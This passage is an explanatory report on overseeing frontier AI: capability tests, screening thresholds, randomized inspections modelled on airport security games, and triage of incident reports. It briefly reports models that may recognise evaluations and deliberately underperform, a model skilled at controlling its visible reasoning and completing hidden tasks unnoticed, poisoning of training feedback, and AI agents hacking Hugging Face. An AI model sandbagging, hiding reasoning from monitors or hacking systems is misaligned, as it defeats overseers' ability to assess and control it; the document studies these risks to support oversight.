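OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks. It treated the system as having High biological capability, meaning it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, although the company had no "definitive evidence" of this. OpenAI argued that each new model had improved only slightly on the last, but that enough small improvements would eventually reach the High level. OpenAI's Boaz Barak said that a release without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply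 irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). The company classified GPT-5 the same way in August.

These decisions resemble the 40% case, but neither company published a probability of danger or an estimate of its safeguards' downsides, so outsiders can't check the calculation. Anthropic did acknowledge that its safeguards use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions.

More than a year of further testing didn't settle whether the models had crossed the threshold. In its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes the models' tests and safeguards, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold". It kept the safeguards because the new model was generally more capable than earlier ones that had them. A developer who had waited for proof might have released several models without safeguards.

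Anthropic has applied the same caution to its higher threshold, which covers help in developing novel weapons. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 did not reach that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It restricted help with some biological research anyway, and did the same for Mythos 5.1. Fable, the version for the general public, has the strict safeguards, while vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement for the models released in November. Letting legitimate researchers through means that precautionary safeguards obstruct less useful work, which strengthens the case for using them early.

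OpenAI's Astra is a case where tests later confirmed the danger. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Astra having reached its highest cybersecurity threshold. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tightened security, paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and continued testing. On 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released Astra as a model that met the threshold, with stronger protections.

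The tests after 7 August still had a purpose, although the reasoning in the 40% case might suggest otherwise. OpenAI still had to decide whether to release the model and how strong its protections should be, and a mistake in either decision would have had serious consequences.

Anthropic applies the value-of-information rule almost explicitly. For some models that don't advance the frontier, it may skip human trials because they are "unlikely to produce results that would change the risk assessment". But it doesn't apply the rule everywhere. It ran three automated tests for known biological weapons on Mythos 5.1, even though the model was going to have the protections whatever the results. Those tests are cheap, so the company probably lost little by running them.

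### Testing in stages

Light tests can help an overseer decide when to run more demanding ones. Google DeepMind first looks at a model's size, origins and scores on general benchmarks, and can add light versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. If a new version of a model seems to have improved enough to undermine the case for its safety, the company runs a full assessment, with outside experts if necessary. METR has published a similar template for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier. It also starts with light tests.

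Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below the level it considers dangerous, so that it has warning if a model might become dangerous before the next full assessment. When a model reaches one, staff analyse how close it is to the danger level and plan a response, which usually means adding safeguards. If the model is far from dangerous, they may raise the alert threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the danger level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document.

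The gap between the two levels should depend on how fast models improve and how often the developer runs a full assessment. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found, they grow by about 78% in three months. A developer who runs a full assessment every three months should therefore set the alert at about 22 hours or lower. With six months between assessments, the alert should be below 13 hours.

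These figures assume steady progress and accurate tests, so a prudent developer would use lower ones. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, recommend safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. All twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without such a definition, a company has little basis for deciding how large its margin should be.

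### Where to set the screening threshold

A lower threshold catches more dangerous models but flags more safe ones. In the example, missing a dangerous model costs £95 million more than guarding it would have, while guarding a safe one wastes £5 million. A miss is therefore 19 times as costly as a false alarm. The table shows four possible thresholds on an invented test that scores models out of 100, assuming each model has a 10% chance of being dangerous.

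| Flag models that score at least | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60% | 2% | £4.39m |
| 70 | 80% | 10% | £2.85m |
| 60 | 95% | 30% | £2.33m |
| 50 | 99% | 60% | £3.30m |

The best of these thresholds is 60, although about three quarters of the models flagged at that threshold are safe. An overseer who judged the test by the share of flagged models that are unsafe would set the threshold too high.

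The developer can reduce the cost of false alarms by following up with a better test. Suppose screening costs £50,000, and an expert study costs £1 million but catches 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flags only 5% of safe ones.

| Approach | Expected cost, including tests |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for every model | £5.00m |
| Screening alone, with a threshold of 60 | £2.38m |
| Expert study of every model | £2.20m |
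| Screening, then a study of each flagged model | £1.91m |

With the study as a second stage, lowering the screening threshold from 60 to 50 would reduce the cost very slightly, to £1.89 million. But the experts would have to study 64% of models instead of 37%, so an overseer short of experts should keep the threshold at 60.

### Expert studies and human trials

Expert studies can reveal problems that automated scores don't show. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Experts who worked with the model found that some of its doses were guesses and some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more. People who already knew the subject caught more of these errors than people who didn't, which matters a great deal if the concern is a novice using a chatbot.

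The table shows some of the published studies. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the figures for Mythos 5.2 from Anthropic's system card.

| Study | Participants | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, tests by biosecurity experts | 7 | 3–5 hours each | Average success of about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried |
| ChatGPT agent, probing by virologists | 2 | About 10 hours | Better than earlier models at long, multi-part requests |
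| Mythos 5.1, defending crops against an engineered fungus | 5 biologists paired with AI specialists | 16 hours | Graders couldn't reliably tell plant-disease specialists' plans from generalists' |
| Mythos 5.2, two research exercises | 16 in each | 16 hours | 13 and 14 of the 16 thought the task impossible in that time without the model |

Developers tend to publish how many hours their tests take rather than how much they cost. The two Mythos 5.2 exercises would have taken up to 512 hours of participants' time. At an assumed £100 an hour, that is about £51,000, not counting recruitment, grading and design. This is far less than the £2.15 million a useful test could be worth in the example.

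The samples are small, and experts disagree. Of three chemistry experts who rated how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone make a weapon, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero. Even a result of 13 out of 16 is consistent with a true share between roughly 55% and 95%, and people may misjudge what they could have done without the model.

A trial with a control group avoids relying on that judgement by comparing people who use the model with people who don't. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, describes one in virology. The control group scored 0.27 on average, and people using Mythos Preview as an agent scored 0.68. Those with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those with an older model, Opus 4.6.

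A careful study is of limited use if nobody has decided what to do with the result. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 fell short of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but complains that the company doesn't make clear what score would have crossed it. This is a fair objection. Before running a study, a developer should write down which results would lead to which actions. Doing so helps the developer check that the study is worth running, and makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

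### What weakens the results

Some tests have become too easy. On a virology test that Anthropic uses, experts averaged 0.22, while Anthropic's three recent models scored between 0.55 and 0.59. A threshold at the experts' average now flags all three, so it can't show which of them needs safeguards. Another test measures whether a model could run an online influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive because the scores seemed too close to the top to be informative and the targets were simulated.

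A high score can also come from something other than the capability being tested. ChatGPT agent could look up answers online, so on some tests OpenAI compared only models that weren't browsing. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that evades screening by the companies that make it, partly because the automatic grader may accept designs that wouldn't work and reject some that would.

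Testing with too little effort can understate what a model can do. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, more training or longer runs might reveal capabilities that its testers missed. A software change can also make a model look weaker. While the nonprofit SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the system apparently stopped searching at length and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on some questions then fell below those of an older model.

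In the first example, suppose poor effort means the test catches only 50% of dangerous models instead of 80%. After a clear result, the chance of danger is still 5.8%, so the developer should add safeguards anyway and the test is worth nothing. A developer who doesn't know this and trusts the clear result faces an expected cost of £5.7 million, which is more than the £5 million it would pay without the test.

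Developers try to avoid this by testing versions trained not to refuse requests, though Anthropic found that even these sometimes refused or underperformed on biology tasks. Google DeepMind says it needs conservative evaluations because attackers may put more effort into drawing out a capability than its own testers do. It makes an exception for AI research because it doubts that outsiders will try much harder than its own staff to speed up that work, so it can use its own rate of progress as evidence.

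Models that recognise evaluations are a harder problem, because they may hide a capability from the experts as well as from the screening test. If 20% of dangerous models deliberately underperform at both stages, the expected cost of two-stage testing in the example rises from £1.91 million to about £3.6 million. Anthropic's monitoring found no deliberate underperformance by Mythos 5.1, but the company also found that the model was unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden tasks unnoticed. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

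### Tests that help with later decisions

The calculation so far counts only a test's effect on one decision about one model. A test that can't change that decision might still show other developers what to expect, help a government write rules or improve the next test. Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence about AI risks is a reason to pass rules that produce more evidence rather than wait. They distinguish rules about what developers may do, like a ban on an ingredient, from rules about how developers do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Mandatory testing would be a rule of the second kind, and its results could help people who had no part in the original decision.

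This objection is right, and an overseer can include some of these benefits in the calculation. Suppose a £3 million human trial wouldn't affect the release of the current model, but evaluators could use its results to improve their cheap test so that it catches 90% of dangerous models instead of 80%. For each later model with a 10% chance of danger, the expected cost would fall from £2.85 million to £1.9 million. The trial would pay for itself after four models. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026, so reaching four models might take less than a year. But the improved test could also become too easy in that time.

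A company that pays for such a trial and publishes the methods gets only part of the benefit, because its competitors can use them too. Public institutes such as AISI therefore have more reason to fund this work than any single developer. They also have a reason to test occasionally in domains that seem safe, since an estimate may be low only because nobody has looked. But people might learn something from almost any test, so an overseer who justifies a test by its future benefits should be able to name a later decision it could change.

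## Making inspections unpredictable

In the example with ten teams, the overseer limited the worst loss to £37.5 million by putting 6.25 teams in domain A and 3.75 in domain B. Some work can't be split like that, because a specialist crew may have to inspect one company at a time or look for one kind of misuse at a time. An attacker who knows what the crew is checking will strike somewhere else.

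An overseer with one such crew can get the same protection by choosing at random, with the right odds, where to send it. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have scheduled checkpoints this way since 2007, and other security forces later copied them.

### How the game works

The method comes from Stackelberg security games, in which a defender commits to an inspection plan and an attacker observes the plan before acting. If the plan is random, the attacker learns how likely each inspection is but not which ones will happen.

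For each target, the game specifies what the defender and the attacker each get from an attack when the target is covered and when it isn't. In an example from Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, the defender gains 5 if the attacked target is covered and loses 20 if it isn't, while the attacker loses 10 if it is covered and gains 30 if it isn't. If the defender covers the target with probability *c*, the attacker's expected payoff is −10*c* + 30(1 − *c*), which is zero at *c* = 0.75. An attacker who gets nothing by not attacking therefore won't attack if coverage is above 75%. With several targets, the attacker does best by attacking the one with the highest expected payoff, and the defender sets the coverage probabilities with that in mind.

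Suppose one crew can fully cover either domain A, where a missed attack costs £100 million, or domain B, where it costs £60 million. The attacker gains whatever the overseer loses. The table shows the expected losses, in millions of pounds, when the attacker knows the plan.

| Plan | Attack on A | Attack on B | Attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cover A | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Always cover B | 100 | 0 | 100 |
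| Alternate, A one day and B the next | 100 on B days | 60 on A days | 100 |
| Toss a coin each day | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Cover A with probability 0.625, B with 0.375 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

A fixed choice leaves a loss of at least £60 million. Alternating is even worse than always covering A, because the attacker can wait for a day when A is uncovered. The best odds make the two domains equally attractive to the attacker, so 100(1 − *p*) = 60*p*, and *p*, the chance of covering A, is 0.625. The minimax division of ten teams gives the same shares. Knowing the odds doesn't help the attacker as long as the overseer keeps each day's choice secret.

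### Airports, flights and harbours

At Los Angeles International Airport, a program called ARMOR chooses which incoming roads get police checkpoints and which terminals the dog teams patrol. By January 2009, police had inspected 285,589 vehicles at checkpoints it scheduled. The police had previously rotated their checkpoints with some random changes, but Jain and colleagues found that the police never used the same road two days in a row. Anyone who saw Monday's checkpoint could therefore tell that the same road would have no checkpoint on Tuesday. People are generally bad at inventing random sequences, which is a good reason to have a computer make the schedule.

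The Federal Air Marshal Service began limited use of a similar program, IRIS, in October 2009 to assign marshals to international flights. The main difficulty was the number of possible assignments. There are about 10⁴¹ ways to put 20 marshals on 1,000 flights, according to the lecture slides *Game Theory and Security* (Tambe, 2022). Milind Tambe's research group built all three systems described here. IRIS starts with a few combinations and adds others that improve the plan, so it never has to list them all.

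The Coast Guard's PROTECT program randomises boat patrols in harbours to make it harder for an observer to predict where a boat will be at any given time. It still sends patrols more often to the most valuable sites. The Coast Guard began using the program in Boston in 2011 and later used a version to protect ferries.

### What the evaluations measured

Much of the evidence comes from simulations. Jain and colleagues ran one with the airport's own data, in which three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the defender an average payoff of 1.11, while six teams sent to terminals with equal probability gave −1.47. In another simulation, which used real flights but invented payoffs, equal probabilities did 19% worse than IRIS across the largest region tested. But both simulations scored the schedules by the quantity the software maximises and assumed the attacker would respond as the software's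 model predicts, so they show how much the software helps if that model is right.

Tests on real patrols have been more varied. Tambe reports that the air marshals' program outperformed an expert human scheduler over six months, and that Boston's patrols became less predictable after they began using PROTECT. The slides also show a 350% increase in the defender's expected payoff in Boston, but that number again depends on the model. A more direct test compared game-theoretic patrols with an expert's patrols over 21 days under identical conditions, counting captures, warnings and violations. Tambe presents the result as favoring game theory. The test seems to have been on Los Angeles trains, where most offenders were presumably fare dodgers rather than terrorists.

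Police at the airport checkpoints also found weapons, including 16 handguns and 1,000 rounds of ammunition on one day in January 2009. These finds aren't clear evidence of deterrence. Police may find more guns because they search better or because more people are carrying them.

None of this shows that the programs reduced terrorist attacks, which would be hard for any study to show. An airport with a 2% chance of an attack each year would have about an 82% chance of going ten years without one, even if its new schedule had no effect. In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) warn that the usual tests in computer science, such as running time and proofs of optimality, may be largely irrelevant to judging such systems.

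Frequent offences are easier to study. Tambe's group also helps rangers predict where poachers will leave snares. In one Cambodian wildlife sanctuary, rangers using the group's predictions found 521 snares a month in 2019, compared with 101 a month in 2018, though poachers may also have set more snares. Fraud with AI, like poaching, is more frequent than terrorism, so an overseer could try randomised inspections for fraud first and count confirmed scams.

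### Where the $100 million comes from

In their 2026 proposal for AI, Kim and colleagues say that security games have saved the US government more than $100 million. They cite two cost-benefit studies. *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2019), one of the two, by von Winterfeldt, Farrow and others, examined ten research products that Coast Guard staff had selected. Its median estimate of the products' combined net benefit was $385 million, with a range from $54 million to $877 million.

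Most of that has nothing to do with patrols. Maya's *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)* (2019) attributes about $256 million to a model that predicts coastal flooding, $35.5 million to PROTECT, and $29 million to ARMOR. The last two total $64.5 million, so the air marshals' program would have to add at least $35.5 million to reach $100 million. The other study, Farrow and von Winterfeldt's *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020), estimates large net benefits for both the air marshals and the airport patrols, but stresses how uncertain the reductions in risk are. Tambe's summary of the savings gives dollar figures for ARMOR and PROTECT but not for IRIS.

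In Maya's calculation, about $3.0 million of the $3.2 million annual benefit at the airport is wages saved by using two patrol teams instead of four. The rest is the value of extra drug and weapon seizures. The calculation doesn't include any prevented attacks, and it assumes that two teams with ARMOR provide the same security as four without it. The airport police are a city force, so the federal government didn't save those wages.

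For PROTECT, the $35.5 million is an estimate of reduced risk, not money the Coast Guard saved. *Risk-Informed Benefit–Cost Analysis for Homeland Security R&D* (Thrift and von Winterfeldt, 2021) describes how analysts estimated the danger to New York's ferries by scaling worldwide records of ferry attacks to New York and using models and expert judgement for the chance that an attack would succeed. Maya counts six past years of use and four future ones, but Tambe dates PROTECT to 2011–2017, so some of the later benefits may never have happened.

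A newer evaluation adds little. Byrd, Maya and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Satisfaction Feedback on R&D Projects*, asked two people about PROTECT, a research staff member and the former director of the centre that funded it. Both estimated that PROTECT had improved operations by 50%.

The $100 million figure adds wages that a police force probably saved to losses from attacks that might never have occurred. It is decent evidence that security forces found the software useful, but weak evidence that AI overseers would save a comparable amount.

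### Assigning reviewers to AI domains

Kim and colleagues would treat coding, medicine and law as targets. An auditing organisation would estimate the harm from a missed failure in each, then use the game to set the odds of sending its human experts and weaker AI models to each one. These reviewers would then test the audited model in the usual ways, such as by trying to get around its safeguards. The organisation could repeat the process while people are using the model.

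The paper also proposes randomly checking the human feedback that developers use to train models. Earlier studies found that corrupting 1–5% of this feedback can noticeably change a model's answers. Suppose someone corrupts 100 of 10,000 feedback comparisons and an auditor checks 200 at random. The auditor has about an 87% chance of checking at least one corrupted comparison. If the auditor recognises only half of the corrupted comparisons, the chance of catching at least one is about 63%. Someone who knew in advance which 200 the auditor would check could corrupt only the others.

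Kim and colleagues propose a research agenda and report no experiments. They name several obstacles to assigning reviewers this way. The game's payoffs need to reflect rare disasters as well as average errors. Nobody has a unified way to represent different kinds of reviewer in the game. Many tasks have several connected steps, so it isn't obvious what should count as one target. Records of past attempts to get around safeguards may also be too limited to predict what attackers will do next.

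The example with one crew shows why rare disasters are a problem. The expected loss is £37.5 million, but the actual loss on a given day is nothing, £60 million or £100 million. Always covering A rules out the largest loss. An overseer who considers a £100 million loss as bad as £300 million could instead solve 300(1 − *p*) = 60*p*, which raises the coverage of A to 83%. An attack on A would then succeed 17% of the time instead of 37.5%, but the expected loss from an attack on B would rise to £50 million. Someone has to decide whether that is worth it, because solving the game doesn't settle the question.

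Another difficulty is deciding who the attacker is. Kim and colleagues let the attacker represent either a person looking for weak spots or uncertainty about where a model will fail. For ordinary failures, a randomised plan can do worse than concentrating on the domain where they are most likely, as the minimax plan did when harms arose by chance. Randomising evaluations may also not affect criminals, who respond to safeguards instead.

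The game fits better when the inspected company is the one that adapts. If a developer knows that this month's inspection will cover fraud, it can move staff onto fraud monitoring for the month and neglect everything else. If it knows only the odds that each area will be inspected, it has a reason to maintain all its monitoring.

### Attackers who misjudge the odds or avoid risk

With the best odds in the one-crew example, an attack on A has a 37.5% chance of gaining £100 million, and an attack on B has a 62.5% chance of gaining £60 million. A cautious attacker would probably choose B and a gambler might choose A, but the expected loss is £37.5 million either way. An attacker who misjudges the odds can't increase this loss. Qian, Haskell and Tambe (2015), in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, prove that defenders can ignore attackers' attitudes to risk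 whenever one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

When the attacker and defender value targets differently, ignoring the attacker's caution can be disastrous for the defender. In one example, a caught attacker loses 1, and an uncaught one gains 1 at the first target or 2 at the second. The standard plan covers the first target 40% of the time and the second 60%, so the attacker's expected gain is 0.2 at either. A cautious attacker prefers the first, where the possible gain is smaller but more likely. The defender gains 1 from catching an attacker at either target. If the defender loses 100 from an uncaught attack on the first target, the standard plan leads to an average loss of 59.6. Always covering the first target would send the attacker to the second, where the defender would lose only 1.

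This kind of caution may be common. Qian and colleagues cite research suggesting that terrorist groups, including al-Qaeda, avoid risk when choosing attacks. Qian's team proposes preparing for every possible degree of caution instead of guessing how cautious an attacker is.

Other models allow for mistakes. In a quantal response model, which the Coast Guard's program uses, attackers are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best. An overseer can exploit mistakes if it is sure about them. Against someone who picks A or B by tossing a coin, always covering A brings the expected loss down to £30 million. But the loss is £60 million if the attacker has been watching, so the fixed plan is better only if the chance that they have been watching is below 25%.

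### Repeated inspections

Attackers can learn the odds by watching. Someone who counted visits to A could estimate its coverage to within about 19 percentage points after 25 inspections and about ten after 100. This does no harm if each draw is independent, because the plan already assumes that attackers know the odds. Patterns in the schedule do much more damage. When Jain and colleagues simulated attackers who watched checkpoints for up to 100 days, ARMOR's schedule did better on average than both a fixed rotation and a random schedule that never used the same road twice in a row.

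The best odds can change when an attacker strikes repeatedly. Suppose an attacker keeps striking until caught and then can't return. With A covered 62.5% of the time, an attacker who sticks to A succeeds 0.6 times on average before being caught, for a total loss of £60 million. One who sticks to B succeeds 1.67 times, for a total of £100 million. The overseer should therefore cover B more often. The two totals are equal, at about £77.5 million, when it covers A 56% of the time and B 44%.

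If banned fraudsters can open new accounts, each attack is like the first, and the odds from a game with only one attack are still right. An overseer should find out what happens to people after a ban before using those odds. It should also recalculate when developers fix the flaws that inspectors find, because the fixes change the losses.

### Inspections that cover several domains

An air marshal can cover several flights on one trip, but only if they connect. Jain and colleagues describe a marshal who can fly either flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3. If the marshal covers flights 1 and 3 half the time each, he or she must cover flight 2 every time, whether or not it needs that much protection. The software therefore draws from a list of possible trips instead of choosing each flight separately.

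AI inspections can overlap in the same way. Suppose one visit can cover domains A and B, because both depend on the same monitoring team, and another can cover B and C. A missed attack on C costs £30 million. If the overseer makes the first visit 77% of the time and the second 23%, the expected loss is about £23 million from an attack on either A or C, and nothing from an attack on B. When each visit covered only one domain, the worst expected loss was £37.5 million.

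An overseer should therefore list the visits its crews can make, including what each would cover and which experts it needs, before working out how likely each visit should be.

### What to publish

An inspection policy might give every large developer a 20% chance of an unannounced inspection each quarter. Publishing that policy can deter misconduct. The schedule, which lists details such as a visit to a particular developer next Tuesday to look for fraud, should stay secret because developers could use it to behave well only when and where they expect inspectors.

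Jain and colleagues argue that a credible randomised policy is an advantage for the defender, while a deterministic one is a liability. They base this on a mathematical result that committing to a random plan never leaves the defender worse off in equilibrium. Bier similarly found that announcing defences is usually safe. Kim and colleagues add that attackers can often learn parts of an auditing policy anyway, so the prudent choice is a policy that would work even if attackers knew it.

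Publishing the exact odds for each domain is riskier, because attackers could use them to find any domain where the overseer has underestimated the loss. A sensible compromise is to publish each company's chance of inspection and promise that every domain has some chance of being included, while keeping the odds for each domain private.

The overseer could publish the schedule after the visits so that outsiders can check whether the inspections matched the policy. It could also give an independent auditor a sealed file of each random draw before the visits. A company that received three visits in a year could then confirm that nobody had singled it out.

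To commit to a plan, an inspector also needs the power to carry it out. A developer could refuse or delay an inconvenient visit from the UK's AI Security Institute, but would find it harder to put off the European Commission, which has legal powers.

### Fairness to the inspected companies

Random inspections treat similar companies differently. Suppose an overseer picks two of ten developers at random each quarter. Each developer has a 41% chance of not being inspected that year, and there is about a one in four chance that at least one will be inspected three or more times. Companies also have to keep staff ready all year, and an inspection could come in the week of a major release.

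The main defence of random inspections is that every company faces the same odds. A fixed rota would share the visits more evenly, but it would let each company prepare for its turn. Even when the dates are unpredictable, a company can reasonably expect to know what inspectors may examine, how long a visit can last and what happens if it fails. If the overseer inspects some companies more often because they pose more risk, it should explain how it decides.

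This reply is persuasive for short visits, but less so if an inspection ties up a small developer's engineers for a month. Exempting a company after each visit would solve that problem but repeat the airport police's mistake with their checkpoints. A better option is to lower the chance of inspection from 20% to 10% for the two developers inspected last quarter and raise it to 22.5% for the other eight. The overseer still makes two visits a quarter, and a company that has just been inspected is half as likely to be inspected again the next quarter, but no company can be sure of avoiding inspection in any quarter.

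## Sorting incoming reports and correcting the priorities

Between inspections, overseers learn about most problems from reports. Developers report incidents, users complain, researchers send in flaws they have found, employees raise concerns, and monitoring software flags suspicious conversations. No overseer can investigate every report, so it has to divide investigators among them much as it divides examiners among domains. The reports can also show that it divided its examiners wrongly, but only if it looks beyond the places where it expects trouble.

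### What arrives

Monitoring alerts are by far the most numerous reports. If software flags one conversation in 10,000, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day produces 10,000 alerts a day. Developers handle nearly all of these themselves and pass only a few on to a regulator. Researchers' findings are much rarer, but each takes longer to check because someone has to reproduce the flaw. User complaints are quick to read and often repetitive. An overseer should merge complaints about the same flaw but keep the count, since ten complaints suggest that people run into the flaw easily.

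California has one of the first official channels for reporting AI incidents. Under SB 53, developers and members of the public can report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Large developers must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which links to the reporting portal. Employees have separate whistleblower protections.

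The table shows how quickly developers must report. The New York deadline comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The European deadlines come from the Code of Practice, because the AI Act only requires reports "without undue delay".

| Rules | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
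| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Enforceable since August 2026 |

Under SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, developers send the 24-hour report to the police or another authority suited to the incident. The reporting form only has to cover the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Someone sorting these reports would also want to know how many people the incident affected and how easily it could happen again. Developers can add details later in an amended report, which matters most when the first deadline is short.

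SB 53 also does some of the sorting in advance. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, so a busy office will probably read the public's last.

### The incident that didn't count

The legal definition of an incident determines which events get reported. According to National Law Review, the definition in California's SB 53 includes loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the hack did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The same incident was reportable in Europe, though future incidents may not be (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*).

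A high reporting threshold keeps the number of reports manageable, but it excludes near misses, which give overseers warnings with the least harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says California should make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. It also lists how to triage that information as one of the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years.

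Nobody outside the office can yet tell how large its backlog is, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymised totals, according to Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The public could send far more reports than developers, who may send few. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only two companies as publicly known to be covered, OpenAI and xAI.

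The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, the longest public count, recorded about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and more than 500 by late 2023, with a peak of 844 in early 2024. It draws on news coverage, so part of the rise may reflect journalists' growing interest in AI. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) projects the monthly total to 2030 under three scenarios. The total reaches about 2,500 in the worst, stays around 1,000 in the middle one and falls below current levels in the best. This range is too wide to help much in deciding how many investigators to hire, but today's offices would fall behind in two of the three scenarios.

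### Four ways to work through a pile

Cebrian and colleagues built a simulation of an office that receives more reports than it can handle. Each month it receives on average 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised crowdsourcing events such as public hacking contests, and 5 from experts. The office spends the first three months measuring the incoming work, then gets enough capacity to handle half of it. Each run lasts 15 months in all, and the researchers ran each of four policies 100 times.

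Two of the policies ignore what a report contains: the office takes reports in order of arrival or picks them at random. Under the priority policy, it scores each report by

priority = log(1 + accessibility × damage)

where accessibility, from 0 to 1, measures how easily people could run into the problem or exploit it. The diversity policy multiplies this score by a measure of how much the report adds to the variety of those already chosen.

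| Policy | Mean damage per handled report | Mean work per handled report | Damage per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Diversity rule | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |

The last column, which divides the first figure by the second, is the fairest comparison, because serious reports take longer and the office has a fixed amount of time. By this measure, priority order does twice as well as random choice, rather than nearly three times as well. The diversity rule scores only about 5% lower than strict priority, although its damage per report is 18% lower. If the simulation is even roughly right, an office can cover a wider range of problems with only a small loss on this measure.

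The averages are not very stable because a few extreme cases contribute a lot to them. One in a hundred of the reports handled in priority order had a damage value above 6,200. Arrival order is unrelated to severity in the model, so the gap between 181 and 205 is probably due to chance.

The logarithm could lead an office to choose small flaws over a much worse one. A flaw with accessibility 0.7 and damage 100 scores 4.3. One with accessibility 0.3 and damage 10,000 scores only 8.0, although the product of its two numbers is 43 times as large. This makes no difference if staff work down the list from the top, because the logarithm doesn't change the order. But the paper's formula has the office choose the set of reports that fits its budget and has the highest total score, and two of the smaller flaws together score 8.5, more than the larger one. The logarithm is meant to keep extreme values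 from dominating, which is reasonable when damage estimates are unreliable. An office that trusts its estimates should add up the products instead.

### What the researchers built in

Expert reports do well under the priority policy largely because the researchers assumed they involve more damage. Under the distributions they chose, the average expert report involves at least ten times as much damage as the average report from an ordinary user. Expert reports also take about five times as much work. They make up 12% of incoming reports but about 35% of the work.

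This assumption may be realistic for a flaw that helps someone make a pathogen. It is less convincing for harms that show up in everyday use. A nurse, for example, may notice that a transcription system drops the word "not" long before any expert does. An office that scored reports by who sent them would make the same assumption without testing it.

The team also tried the scoring on 152,296 real conversations flagged as toxic, taken from a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. They treated each flagged conversation as a report. They measured damage by the highest score from software that detects insults, threats, obscenity and similar language, and accessibility by the number of turns in the conversation, up to ten.

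Toxicity is a poor stand-in for harm. A user who swears at a chatbot can score high, while a polite conversation about growing anthrax may score close to zero. The priority policy necessarily handled high-scoring conversations first, because the researchers calculated the priority from the same scores. So this test shows that the method can run on a large real dataset, but not that it would find the reports that matter.

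### When people stop reporting

The simulation's most interesting part is a feedback loop. Each group has an incentive to report, which rises when the office handles more of its reports than the group expects and falls when it handles fewer. The rule for each month is

new incentive = old incentive × [1 + γ × (share handled − share expected)]

where γ sets how fast people react. The incentive can't go below 0.5 or above 1.5.

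Suppose γ is 0.2 and everyone expects the office to handle half of their reports (both numbers are only for illustration). If the office handles 20% of users' reports, users' incentive to report shrinks by 6% a month and reaches the lower limit within a year. If it handles 80% of experts' reports, their incentive reaches the upper limit in seven months. If the number of reports changes in proportion to the incentive, users then send about 12 reports a month instead of 25, and experts send seven or eight instead of five.

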